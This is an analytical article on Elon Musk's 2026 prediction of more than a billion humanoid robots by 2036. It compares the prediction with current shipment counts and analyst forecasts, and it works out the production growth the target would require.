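# Elon Musk's prediction of more than a billion humanoid robots within ten years

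## What did Elon Musk predict about humanoid robots?

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs. On 1 September 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told a meeting of government ministers that in ten years the world would have well over a billion of them. That would be at least one robot for every eight people now alive. Musk has also said for several years that robots will eventually outnumber people.

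Musk has a direct interest in this forecast because Tesla makes a humanoid robot, Optimus, which it announced in 2021. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) reported that Tesla, in its filing for the third quarter of 2026, said it was taking steps toward large-scale production of Optimus. A billion robots would be an enormous market for something Tesla wants to sell. Musk presumably also sees more of the engineering and the costs than most outside forecasters do, so his interest is a good reason to check his numbers rather than ignore them.

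### The address in Chapel Hill

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together account for most of the world's economic output. Its Innovation Ministerial, a two-day meeting on technology policy, opened on 1 September at the Carolina Inn in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Musk joined by video and was the first invited speaker, according to ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers* (2026). Some early accounts name the wrong meeting. *马斯克：AI或令全球经济增长20%-30%* (杨, 2026) placed the speech at a gathering of G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in Asheville, also in North Carolina, but that meeting had ended the day before Musk spoke. The YouTube channel of the Spanish newspaper Diario AS carried a recording of the address.

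Robots were only part of Musk's speech. He also warned of an electricity shortage for AI chips in 2027, predicted that AI would soon write software better than any person can, and asked governments to treat new technology as "default legal as opposed to default illegal". Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the US technology adviser who co-hosted the meeting, similarly urged countries not to write entirely new rules for AI. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the same officials to set up safety tests. Musk made his forecast while arguing for light regulation, which would suit a company preparing to sell a new kind of machine.

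According to *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, Musk said of the world in ten years, "I would say there are well over a billion humanoid robots." He then estimated that each robot could produce five times what a human worker produces, and concluded, "The billion humanoid robots will be more productive than all humans combined."

News reports differ on whether five was a minimum or a maximum. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, gave the figure as "at least five times", while *Elon Musk anticipa una revolución de robots humanoides* (2026), in the Colombian magazine Semana, gave it as up to five times. Musk's last claim depends on this figure. If each robot did the work of five full-time human workers, a billion robots would do the work of five billion people. That is fewer than the 8 billion or so people alive, but many of those are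 children or retired, and Musk was presumably comparing the robots with the people who work. If he meant the output of one full-time worker for every living person, he would need 1.6 billion robots, which "well over a billion" could just about cover.

He also predicted how much the world economy would grow, but accounts of the figure conflict. In each, he expected AI alone to add 20 to 30 per cent, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year. The Standard reported that humanoid robots could make that growth ten times larger, which would leave the economy at three to four times its present size. *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026), from the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, reported that the economy itself would become ten or more times larger.

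### The forecasts of May and late September

Musk forecast the number of robots on two other occasions in 2026. In an interview with Forbes on 18 May, EconoTimes reported, he said he expected at least 100 million humanoid robots worldwide in five years, and perhaps as many as a billion. On 23 September, three weeks after the G20 meeting, he spoke to the finance channel of China Central Television, the state broadcaster. 央视网's *央视财经专访马斯克，这些热点问题回应了！* (2026), the broadcaster's write-up, quotes him as predicting at least 1 billion in ten years or less, perhaps 10 billion in 15 years, and possibly 100 billion in 20.

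He also told the Chinese interviewer that everyone could have a robot to look after elderly parents, mind the children or give them private lessons. He said one person might direct hundreds, thousands or even tens of thousands of physical robots and software agents. His larger figures make more sense if people direct robots in such numbers. Ten billion robots would be slightly more than one for each person alive today, and 100 billion would be about twelve each, far more than a household needs for chores. To reach the 20-year figure, most of the robots would have to work in businesses.

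Only the forecast from the Chinese interview implies a date for robots outnumbering people, because its total passes 8 billion between the tenth and 15th years. Estimating a date from the Forbes and G20 forecasts requires an assumption about growth after they end. Musk has suggested that the number of robots could roughly double each year, so the table below uses that rate for those two forecasts. For the Chinese interview, it assumes steady percentage growth between his ten-year and 15-year figures.

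| Where and when | What Musk forecast | When it falls due | When robots would pass 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes, 18 May 2026 | At least 100 million, perhaps 1 billion | May 2031 | 2034 if there are 1 billion in 2031; 2037 if there are 100 million |
| G20 ministerial, 1 September 2026 | Well over 1 billion | September 2036 | 2039 or somewhat earlier |
| Chinese state television, 23 September 2026 | At least 1 billion, perhaps 10 billion, possibly 100 billion | September 2036, 2041 and 2046 | Early 2041 |

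The human population will itself grow in the meantime, but at these speeds that moves the crossing by only a few months.

The two September statements predict a billion or more humanoid robots by 2036. This is consistent with the May interview, in which Musk's lower bound for 2031 was 100 million and a billion was the most he thought possible. If the world had 100 million robots in May 2031, the number would need to grow by a little over 50 per cent a year to reach a billion by September 2036. The May interview also provides an earlier date for checking the prediction. If the world has far fewer than 100 million humanoid robots in the middle of 2031, Musk will have missed his lower bound, and reaching a billion by 2036 will require much faster growth.

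Musk's claim that robots will outnumber people predates all of these numbers. Fortune reported it in *Elon Musk says that A.I. ‘humanoid robots’ will eventually outnumber people* (2023), and Musk repeated it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Humanoid robots and AI take centre stage as Musk joins Davos 2026* (2026).

### The reasons he gives

At the G20 meeting Musk described the usefulness of a humanoid robot as a product of three things: the quality of its AI software, the power of the chip it carries, and the mechanical skill of the robot, above all of its hands. In the account by InternetUA, he holds that all three are growing exponentially. As a formula:

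usefulness = software × chip × dexterity

Because gains in software, chips and hands multiply, modest progress in each produces fast progress overall. If all three double, the robot becomes eight times as useful. But a lack of progress in one can also undermine Musk's prediction. If software and chips double while hands stay the same, the gain is only fourfold, and a robot that cannot grip a cable or a shirt button is not much use for wiring or dressing someone, however well it plans the job.

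Musk's claim about robot hands is also much harder to check than the other two parts of his formula. Chips have improved exponentially for decades, and AI software has recently improved very quickly. Hands may be improving fast too, as Musk says, but there is no generally accepted unit of dexterity for measuring whether it doubles on a schedule.

Usefulness might make people want robots, but to explain how a billion could be built in ten years, Musk argues that robots will build robots. He called this a recursive effect and, as IANS reported, said that it would develop slowly at first and then expand rapidly. It works like compound interest, because robots working in factories help make more robots, which then go to work themselves. At the start the effect is close to nothing, because people do nearly all of the work. For robot labour alone to double the population each year, each existing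 robot would have to contribute an average of one new robot a year, plus replacements for those that wear out. Each robot's contribution would include its share of the mining, parts and new factory buildings as well as final assembly.

According to InternetUA's summary of his argument, Musk acknowledged that putting AI into the physical world takes longer than releasing software, because it requires building complicated supply chains and moving matter around.

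InternetUA's *Маск прогнозує 100 млрд людиноподібних роботів* (2026), citing the Chinese state's international channel CGTN, reports that Musk thinks the number of robots could about double every year, and so grow tenfold every three to four years. A quantity that doubles yearly does grow tenfold in about 3.3 years, but the dates he gave on Chinese television imply slower growth. Each tenfold step after the first billion takes five years, which means the number of robots is multiplied by about 1.6 each year. Yearly doubling would turn a billion robots in 2036 into 32 billion by 2041, but he said perhaps 10 billion.

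In Davos, Musk had described the output of a robot economy as the number of robots times the average output per robot, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. This is true by definition, but it separates two claims that are often made together, one about how many robots there will be and one about how much each will produce. In 2036 there could be a billion robots that each do half a person's work, or 50 million that each do the work of five people.

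### What counts as a humanoid robot, and what the billion counts

Musk does not define "humanoid" in any of his quoted forecasts. He compared future household robots to C-3PO and R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, according to the InternetUA article on his Chinese interview, but only C-3PO has a human shape. His emphasis on hands and housework suggests he means a machine that can do a range of physical jobs in places built for people.

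Market statistics often use a wider definition. The research firm Frost & Sullivan estimated that companies sold 36,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026. According to EconoTimes, that total includes small robots, wheeled robots and robots that only perform pre-programmed movements. Only 6,000 were full-size humanoids with "embodied intelligence", meaning roughly that AI controls the body in response to what the robot senses. For 2025, Frost & Sullivan put sales at 35,000. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, put them at about 7,000, but it counted only robots for industrial and professional use, which excluded consumer and military models. Whether Musk's forecast comes true may therefore depend on whether small toy robots count as humanoids.

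Most market figures, including all of those in the last paragraph, also can't be compared directly with Musk's because they count sales over some period. His figure is for the installed base, the number of robots in existence and working at a given date. The installed base equals all sales so far minus the robots that have broken down or been scrapped. If a company sells 100 robots a year and each lasts five years, its customers will have about 500 working robots from the fifth year on, or about 200 if each robot lasts only two years.

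The lifetime of a robot therefore matters to the forecast almost as much as the rate of production. A robot bought in 2030 and scrapped in 2034 will not count toward Musk's billion in 2036. An analyst's forecast of sales in a single year cannot confirm or refute his number without sales figures for the surrounding years and an estimate of how long the robots last.

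## How many humanoid robots are there now, and how many do analysts expect?

By early December 2026, manufacturers had probably shipped between 70,000 and 100,000 humanoid robots in total, most of them within the previous twelve months. Perhaps 15,000 of these were full-size machines controlled by AI, the kind closest to what Musk describes. Both figures are rough estimates based on sales, which are themselves uncertain. Research firms' highest sales count for 2025 is five times their lowest.

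### Why the counts disagree

The lowest count for 2025 is about 7,000, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which leaves out consumer and military models. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), the federation counts a robot as humanoid if it looks like a person and works autonomously in an environment designed for people, even if it has no legs. This was the federation's first count of humanoids, and its data came from suppliers and national industry associations. The federation invited every supplier to take part in the survey, but the total may leave out makers that did not respond (IFR, 2026).

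The highest count for the same year is Frost & Sullivan's 35,000, which presumably includes small and simple robots, as the firm's 2026 figure does. Including small robots makes a large difference to the count. CGTN (2026) reported estimates from the research firm IDC that put 2025 shipments at about 18,000. The largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai, shipped about 5,200 of them, but only 1,300 of those, about a quarter, were full-size.

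The research firms' estimates are much closer for the two biggest makers than for the rest. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports an estimate by the London consultancy Omdia that AgiBot shipped 5,168 robots in 2025. This is very close to IDC's figure. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 robots in total and attributed 31 per cent of them, or about 5,000, to AgiBot (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). For Unitree, the second-biggest maker, Omdia estimated 4,200, and Counterpoint's 27 per cent share is about 4,300. All other makers account for about 3,600 robots in Omdia's count and 6,700 in Counterpoint's. If Frost & Sullivan has similar figures for the two leaders, it must have counted around 25,000 robots from other makers. So most of the disagreement is probably about small companies and simple machines.

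The totals also depend on when a robot is counted. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that Chinese companies produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world total. Counterpoint's figure for that year covers installations, while Omdia and IDC count shipments. A robot shipped in December and installed in February therefore falls into different years in different counts. In a market that more than doubles each year, this can change the totals by thousands.

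Counts for the first half of 2026 differ just as much. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reported 19,100 shipments, citing the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gave more than 22,000, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reported nearly 25,000, citing IDC.

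Chinese industry groups published higher numbers. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), an alliance that promotes uses for humanoid robots counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a committee presented a figure of more than 40,000 at a robot conference in Beijing. Industry groups have a reason to count generously, but a broad definition of humanoid robots could also explain most of the difference, since Frost & Sullivan, which is not a Chinese industry group, found 36,000.

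| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | About 7,000 | – | Industrial and professional models only |
| Omdia | Over 13,000 | – | Shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | About 16,000 | Over 22,000 | Installations in 2025, shipments in 2026 |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 | Shipments |
| IDC | About 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 | Shipments |
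| Chinese application alliance | – | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
| Frost & Sullivan | 35,000 | 36,000 | Sales, including small, wheeled and pre-programmed models |
| Chinese industry committee | – | Over 40,000 | Chinese makers only |

### From shipments to an installed base

Adding up shipments gives an estimate of how many humanoid robots exist. IDC's growth rate of 508 per cent for 2025 implies that makers shipped about 3,000 in 2024, and earlier years add little to the total. Counterpoint puts shipments at 16,000 for 2025. It puts them at over 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That makes about 57,000 by the end of September. If makers kept up the third-quarter pace in October and November, they had shipped nearly 70,000 by early December.

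Frost & Sullivan, using a wider category, counts 71,000 robots for 2025 and the first half of 2026 combined. Five more months at the same rate would bring that to about 100,000. Neither total excludes robots that have broken down or gone into storage, so the number working is lower, though most of these machines are less than a year old.

The estimate for more capable humanoids, those that are full-size and controlled by AI, is weaker. Frost & Sullivan counted 6,000 sold in the first half of 2026. If sales since July have at least kept pace, and companies sold a few thousand in 2025, about 15,000 now exist. A billion would be more than 60,000 times that number, and more than 10,000 times the current number of humanoids of every kind.

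Humanoids are also a small part of robotics. Reuters reported that companies installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, mostly arms and other machines built for particular factory jobs, and bought about 199,000 service robots for transport, hospitality and cleaning.

### Who makes them

AgiBot and Unitree made about three-quarters of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research estimated that AgiBot shipped 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000. The next three companies, also Chinese, were Galbot with over 1,100, UBTech with about 1,000 and Leju with 650.

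AgiBot's lead has since shrunk. HumanoidMegaHub, a trade site, reported from Counterpoint's figures that shipments rose 45 per cent in the third quarter, while AgiBot's share fell from 43 per cent to 28.8 per cent and UBTech moved up to third. The 45 per cent must be growth over the previous quarter, because makers shipped only about 16,000 robots in all of 2025. AgiBot's new share amounts to about 4,600 robots, slightly fewer than its quarterly average earlier in the year, so other companies supplied all of the growth. UBTech has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S industrial robots to 5,000, from between 2,000 and 3,000.

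AgiBot's production figures fit these estimates. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reported that the company had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September, while Counterpoint's figures for AgiBot in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 19,300. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Counterpoint may well get some of its data from AgiBot.

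Estimates of China's share of the world total range from about 85 to 97 per cent. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of about 85 per cent for 2025 from the British bank Barclays. For the first half of 2026, IDC estimated 95 per cent and Smart Analytics Global 97 per cent. Smart Analytics Global estimated that most of the robots, more than 85 per cent, also went to customers in China.

American makers shipped very few robots in 2025. CGTN (2026) reported in January that Omdia put Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla in a group of companies that shipped between 150 and 500 each. But American companies are well funded. O'Brien (2025), in *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots*, reported a McKinsey count of about 50 companies worldwide that had each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids. About 20 of them were in China and 15 in North America, although Chinese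 companies made nearly all of the sales.

McKinsey partner Ani Kelkar partly credited Chinese government incentives for component makers and robot buyers. Low prices also help. Unitree's machines were the most common humanoids at the Silicon Valley conference O'Brien attended, partly because American researchers buy them to test their own software.

Humanoid robots are still a small business. IDC put worldwide revenue from them at about $440 million in 2025, or roughly $24,000 per robot. Full-size models brought in 41.6 per cent of that revenue. Some makers already earn a profit, though. Global Times reported that Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, a margin of about 21 per cent. Its four-legged robots contributed to that profit. Humanoids accounted for just over half of its revenue in 2025, according to I-Connect007's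 *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*.

### What buyers do with them

IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) estimated that more than 85 per cent of the humanoid robots deployed in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold that year were not doing productive work. Carmakers, among the first industrial customers, had "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

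Companies buy humanoid robots for data collection because AI that controls a robot's body learns partly from recordings of robots doing tasks, and few such recordings exist. They have the robots repeat tasks such as folding or sorting, then train software on the recordings. Leju's robots, for example, work in several centres that do this. These purchases are investments in robots that might be useful later. Far more customers may follow if the training succeeds, but this part of the demand could disappear if it fails.

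Entertainment, research and data collection together still accounted for more than 60 per cent of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint reports that companies in China rent out AgiBot's small X2 robots for shows, and that researchers and teachers are the main market for Unitree's G1. Service and guidance accounted for about 19 per cent of shipments, manufacturing 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent. So roughly 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses in those six months, including AgiBot's G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts.

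Smart Analytics Global gives a very different estimate, with more than 70 per cent of shipments going to industrial and commercial use. It may count a robot rented out to dance at a shopping centre as commercial, which would explain much of the difference. Its figure would then be a poor measure of how many robots do a job that a person would otherwise do.

The growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places, according to DIGITIMES. Some of the robots there do practical work. Galbot has a partnership with the delivery company Meituan to run robots in pharmacies, although Counterpoint notes that unstaffed shops like these are also places to gather training data. In the United States, Agility Robotics makes Digit, which carries plastic crates in warehouses. O'Brien reported in 2025 that the online retailer Mercado Libre would use Digit at a site in Texas.

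### What analysts expect

Forecasts for 2026 range from about 50,000 to 90,000 shipments, and those for 2030 range from 500,000 to 1.2 million. In the table below, Morgan Stanley's forecast, like Musk's, is for the total number of robots in use, while the others are for annual sales.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Method or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | August 2026 | Over 50,000 sold in 2026 | Projection from its tracking of makers |
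| Smart Analytics Global | August 2026 | About 60,000 sold in 2026; 500,000 in 2030 | Research firm's market projection |
| IDC | April 2026 | Over 510,000 sold in 2030 | Growth of nearly 95 per cent a year, with separate rates for each type of robot |
| Bank of America | Reported September 2026 | 90,000 sold in 2026; 1.2 million in 2030 | Bank's market estimate |
| Omdia | Reported June 2026 | Over 1 million a year by the early 2030s | Research firm's market projection |
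| Goldman Sachs | February 2024 | 1.4 million sold in 2035 | Bank model of demand and falling production costs |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | About 1 billion in use by 2050 | Jobs that robots could do, combined with adoption rates and prices |

Even the highest 2030 forecast is far below what Musk expects. If sales grow by the same percentage each year from Bank of America's 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, makers will ship about 2.4 million robots in total over that period. Musk's lower bound for May 2031 is 100 million, around 40 times as many. On IDC's numbers, total shipments from 2026 to 2030 would be about a million.

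The forecasts from early 2026 already look too low. In April, the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce predicted that China's output would rise by 94 per cent in 2026, but Counterpoint counted 138 per cent more shipments worldwide in the first nine months than in all of 2025. Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 in China for the year. If Chinese buyers took 85 per cent of the robots Counterpoint counted, they had received about 32,000 by the end of September. IDC's growth rate, applied evenly from 2025, would give 35,000 shipments for 2026, but IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first six months.

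Counterpoint's August forecast of 50,000 will probably turn out low as well. To reach it, makers need to ship only 12,000 robots in the fourth quarter, 25% fewer than in the third. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 may be too high, depending on what the bank counts. The year's total seems likely to be near 55,000 by Counterpoint's definition. By Frost & Sullivan's definition, sales would reach 72,000 even without any growth after June.

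Some of the longer-range forecasts have gone up too. In 2024 Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the 2035 market from $6 billion to $38 billion and its shipment forecast about fourfold, citing faster progress in AI and a 40 per cent fall in the cost of making a robot. In 2025 Bank of America forecast a million sales in 2030, and it now expects 1.2 million. These revisions are evidence in Musk's favour, since analysts who keep revising upward may still be too cautious. But a fourfold revision is small compared with the difference between these forecasts and his. Also, much of the recent growth came from shows and public venues, which need a limited number of robots.

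### How Morgan Stanley gets to a billion

Morgan Stanley also expects more than a billion humanoid robots, but 14 years later than Musk does. It expects slow adoption until the mid-2030s and much faster growth after that. About 90 per cent of the robots would work in industry and commerce.

The bank's method starts from jobs. In an earlier forecast for the United States, its analysts went through more than 800 occupations in government labour statistics and judged which ones a humanoid robot could do. Then they estimated how quickly employers would adopt the robots. In simplified form, a forecast of this kind is a short calculation:

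robots in use = workers × share of jobs robots could do × share of those jobs that go to robots ÷ workers replaced by each robot

The following numbers are illustrative and not Morgan Stanley's. The world has about 3.5 billion workers. Suppose robots could do 40 per cent of their jobs, or 1.4 billion, and employers give two-thirds of those jobs to robots by 2050. If each robot replaces one worker, there would be about 930 million robots.

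The result depends most on the adoption rate, which is two-thirds here. Reasonable estimates of the share of jobs that robots could do might range from 30 to 60 per cent, which changes the result by a factor of two. Adoption in 2050 could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 70 per cent, a factor of 14. No one can estimate future adoption well from present behaviour, because so few employers have used humanoids for ordinary work.

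Morgan Stanley expects the price of a humanoid robot in rich countries to fall from about $200,000 in 2024 to about $50,000 by 2050. In poorer countries that use Chinese parts, it expects the price to be as little as $15,000. A $50,000 robot that lasts five years costs $10,000 a year before electricity and repairs, which is less than an American warehouse worker earns but more than many workers in South Asia or Africa do. Most of the world's workers live outside the rich countries, so a forecast of a billion robots depends heavily on the lower price.

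If each robot could do the work of five people, as Musk claims, employers would need only about 190 million robots to do the jobs in this calculation. A billion such robots would be needed only if they also did a great deal of work that people do not do today, or worked in homes, where there is no wage to replace. Homes account for most of the 3 billion humanoids that Bank of America forecast in 2025 for 2060, but for less than a tenth of Morgan Stanley's forecast.

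Some banks forecast the market's dollar value instead of the number of robots. Ngo reported that RBC Capital Markets, a Canadian investment bank, forecasts a "total addressable market" of $9 trillion by 2050, with more than 60 per cent of it in China. That figure is what sellers could earn if they reached every potential customer, rather than a forecast of sales.

Optimistic forecasts help the businesses of both banks and research firms. Banks earn fees when robot makers sell shares to the public, as Unitree did in Shanghai in 2026, and when clients trade those shares. Research firms sell reports and advice to companies in the industry. However, a firm whose forecasts were always wildly wrong would presumably lose customers.

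The IFR, the most sceptical of these organisations, stated in May 2026 that mass adoption of humanoids as general factory helpers or in private households would not happen in the near or medium term. It has interests too, as many of its members make the conventional industrial robots that humanoids might one day replace.

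## How fast would production have to grow to reach a billion?

For a billion humanoid robots to exist by September 2036, their number would have to multiply by about 2.6 every year for ten years, doubling roughly every nine months. Sales are now growing faster than this, but the industry would have to keep up the pace until it sold about 600 million robots a year, more than six times the number of cars the world now makes.

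### Growth in the number of robots

The formula for compound growth gives the required rate:

N(t) = N₀ × gᵗ

Here N₀ is the installed base at the start, t is the number of years, and g is the factor by which the installed base grows each year. If every robot ever shipped still works, the installed base in September 2026 was about 57,000 by Counterpoint's definition and about 90,000 by Frost & Sullivan's wider one. Starting from a round figure of 80,000, the installed base would have to grow 12,500-fold to reach a billion. Over ten years, g is the tenth root of 12,500, or about 2.57.

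| Starting number, autumn 2026 | Growth factor needed | Doubling time | Robots after ten years of yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57,000 (Counterpoint's definition) | 2.66 | 8.5 months | 58 million |
| 80,000 (round figure) | 2.57 | 8.8 months | 82 million |
| 90,000 (Frost & Sullivan's definition) | 2.54 | 8.9 months | 92 million |
| 15,000 (full-size and controlled by AI) | 3.04 | 7.5 months | 15 million |

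Errors in the starting number matter little over ten years. If there are 50 per cent more robots than anyone has counted, the required annual growth factor falls by only 4 per cent. The definition of a humanoid matters more. If only full-size robots controlled by AI count, their number would have to triple every year.

Doubling once a year, the rate that InternetUA attributes to Musk, is too slow. Starting from 80,000, it gives 82 million robots in 2036, about a twelfth of his forecast, and a billion only in 2040. Musk may have meant the rate to apply to a later stage of growth, in which case growth before that stage would have to be faster than doubling every year.

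Musk's May forecast of at least 100 million robots by 2031 requires much faster growth than his prediction of a billion by 2036. The number of robots in use would have to grow 4.6-fold every year until 2031. If it instead grew at a constant rate to reach a billion in 2036, it would be only about 6.5 million in May 2031, so Musk's 2031 forecast could be far too high and his 2036 prediction could still be right.

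Recent growth has been fast enough for either the G20 forecast or something close to the May one. Worldwide shipments grew about sixfold in 2025 on IDC's figures, and will grow about 3.4-fold in 2026 if they reach 55,000 by Counterpoint's definition. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that humanoid production had been doubling every six months and calculated that this trend would lead to about 75 million humanoids in 2031. If the trend continued, the total would pass a billion in 2033, three years early.

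But Denain and Rivière do not trust this trend, because a company can go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand much more easily than from 500,000 to a million, and because few of today's buyers want humanoids for useful work. They still count the trend as some evidence, since humanoid production is growing faster than that of many other products at a similar stage and makers have barely begun to automate their production lines.

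### Growth in annual sales

The number of robots that factories would have to make each year gives a better idea of the difficulty. If makers sell S robots in 2026 and multiply their sales by r every year after that, their total sales from 2026 to the end of 2036 are:

S × (r¹¹ − 1) ÷ (r − 1)

This leaves out the 20,000 or so robots made before 2026 and assumes for now that none wear out. It also gives Musk four extra months, because his ten years end in September. With S at 55,000, total sales reach a billion if r is 2.54.

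| Year | Robots sold that year | Total sold since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 354,000 | 548,000 |
| 2030 | 2.3 million | 3.7 million |
| 2032 | 14.6 million | 24 million |
| 2034 | 94 million | 155 million |
| 2035 | 239 million | 394 million |
| 2036 | 606 million | 1 billion |

About 60 per cent of the billion robots would be sold in the final year and 84 per cent in the final two, because when sales grow this fast, each year's sales exceed those of all earlier years combined. At the end of 2034, less than two years before the deadline, the world would have less than a sixth of the robots Musk predicted.

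World car production is about 90 million a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). On this path, robot makers would match that output in 2034 and make more than six times as many units in 2036. At a Tesla fan event in July 2025, Musk imagined Tesla making a billion robots a year, but called this hypothetical and said there was a "long way to go", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts $30 Trillion From Tesla’s Robots, Calls AI ‘Supersonic Tsunami’* (2025). His forecast for 2036 requires the world to make more than half that many that year.

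Starting from a higher figure reduces the required growth rate only slightly, while slow growth in the next few years means production would have to grow much faster afterwards. The table below repeats the calculation for other estimates of 2026 sales and for two of the analysts' forecasts for 2030.

| Sales figure used | Growth factor needed from then until 2036 | Sales in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 in 2026 (Counterpoint's definition) | 2.54 | 606 million |
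| 72,000 in 2026 (Frost & Sullivan's definition) | 2.46 | 594 million |
| 90,000 in 2026 (Bank of America's forecast) | 2.41 | 585 million |
| 1.2 million in 2030 (Bank of America's forecast) | 2.85 | 650 million |
| 500,000 in 2030 (Smart Analytics Global's forecast) | 3.35 | 700 million |

If Bank of America is right about 2030, sales would then have to nearly triple every year for six years. Growth would have to speed up as the industry got larger, but growth usually slows as an industry expands.

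### Replacing worn-out robots

Nobody knows how long a heavily used humanoid would last. Todd assumed it would work around the clock for three years. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, one reader pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and would probably need two new engines and three new transmissions, if it survived at all. Robots that work only a few hours a day might last much longer.

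Replacing worn-out robots would add little to the production needed to reach a billion. Nearly all of the robots would be less than three years old in 2036, because makers would have sold relatively few before 2033. Even if every robot lasted only three years, makers would need to sell about 65 million more, which would raise the required growth factor from 2.54 to 2.55.

| Lifetime of a robot | Extra sales needed by the end of 2036 | Yearly sales that maintain a billion robots | Eventual number of robots if sales stay at 606 million a year |
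|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 65 million | 333 million | 1.8 billion |
| 5 years | 10 million | 200 million | 3.0 billion |
| 10 years | Fewer than 100,000 | 100 million | 6.1 billion |

How long each robot lasts matters far more once sales level off. At a steady 200 million robots a year, the world would end up with a billion if each lasted five years, but only 600 million if each lasted three.

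Musk also claims that robots will outnumber people. Even if each robot lasted ten years, sales of 606 million a year would never sustain 8 billion robots, so production would have to keep growing well after the first billion.

Maintaining a billion robots takes between a sixth and a little over half of the factory capacity needed to reach a billion by 2036. If customers wanted no more than a billion, much of the capacity investors had paid for would stand idle soon after it opened. Companies would therefore have a reason to build fewer factories and reach a billion later.

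### How fast other products have grown

Some industries have grown 2.5-fold a year or more, mostly in wartime. Denain and Rivière estimated how fast production grew before and after a sudden need forced manufacturers to expand. Growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War. Growth in American tank production rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold a year.

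The table combines some of their figures with approximate growth rates for electric cars and smartphones.

| Product | Growth factor per year | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots on the path to a billion, 2026–2036 | 2.5 | 55,000 to 606 million a year |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 | Almost nothing to a full industry in four years |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47 | Tens of thousands a year at the peak |
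| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 | Tens of thousands a year at the peak |
| Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 2.3 | A few thousand to 81,000 a year |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.9 | Tens of thousands a year at the peak |
| Electric cars, 2012–2024 | 1.5 | A little over 100,000 to about 17 million a year |
| Smartphones, 2007–2013 | 1.4 | About 120 million to 1 billion a year |
| Drones, 2022–2025 | 1.3 | 16 million a year in 2025 |
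| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, 2022–2025 | 1.2 | 33 million a year in 2025 |
| Robot arms, 2022–2025 | 1.1 | 570,000 a year in 2025 |

The products whose output grew fastest started from very little. American factories built about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, their best year, which is close to the number of humanoid robots Bank of America expects makers to sell in 2026. An aircraft takes far more material and labour than a robot, so counting units understates what those factories did. Still, output in the wartime cases grew only to roughly the level humanoid makers have reached today, so those cases provide little evidence about the next 10,000-fold increase.

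Smartphones are the best precedent for the scale, because their makers now sell more than a billion a year. But annual smartphone sales took six years to grow about eightfold, from a starting point of over 100 million. On the path to a billion robots, makers would have to go from 94 million a year to 606 million in two years, and a humanoid robot is much bigger and more complicated than a phone.

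Four-legged robots are a better comparison for the next few years. They share many parts and several manufacturers with humanoids, and Denain and Rivière consider their growth more reliable because companies use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by over 90 per cent and sell basic models for about $1,600. Production of four-legged robots doubled about every ten months, only a little slower than humanoid production would need to, but no one has yet sustained that rate into the millions of robots.

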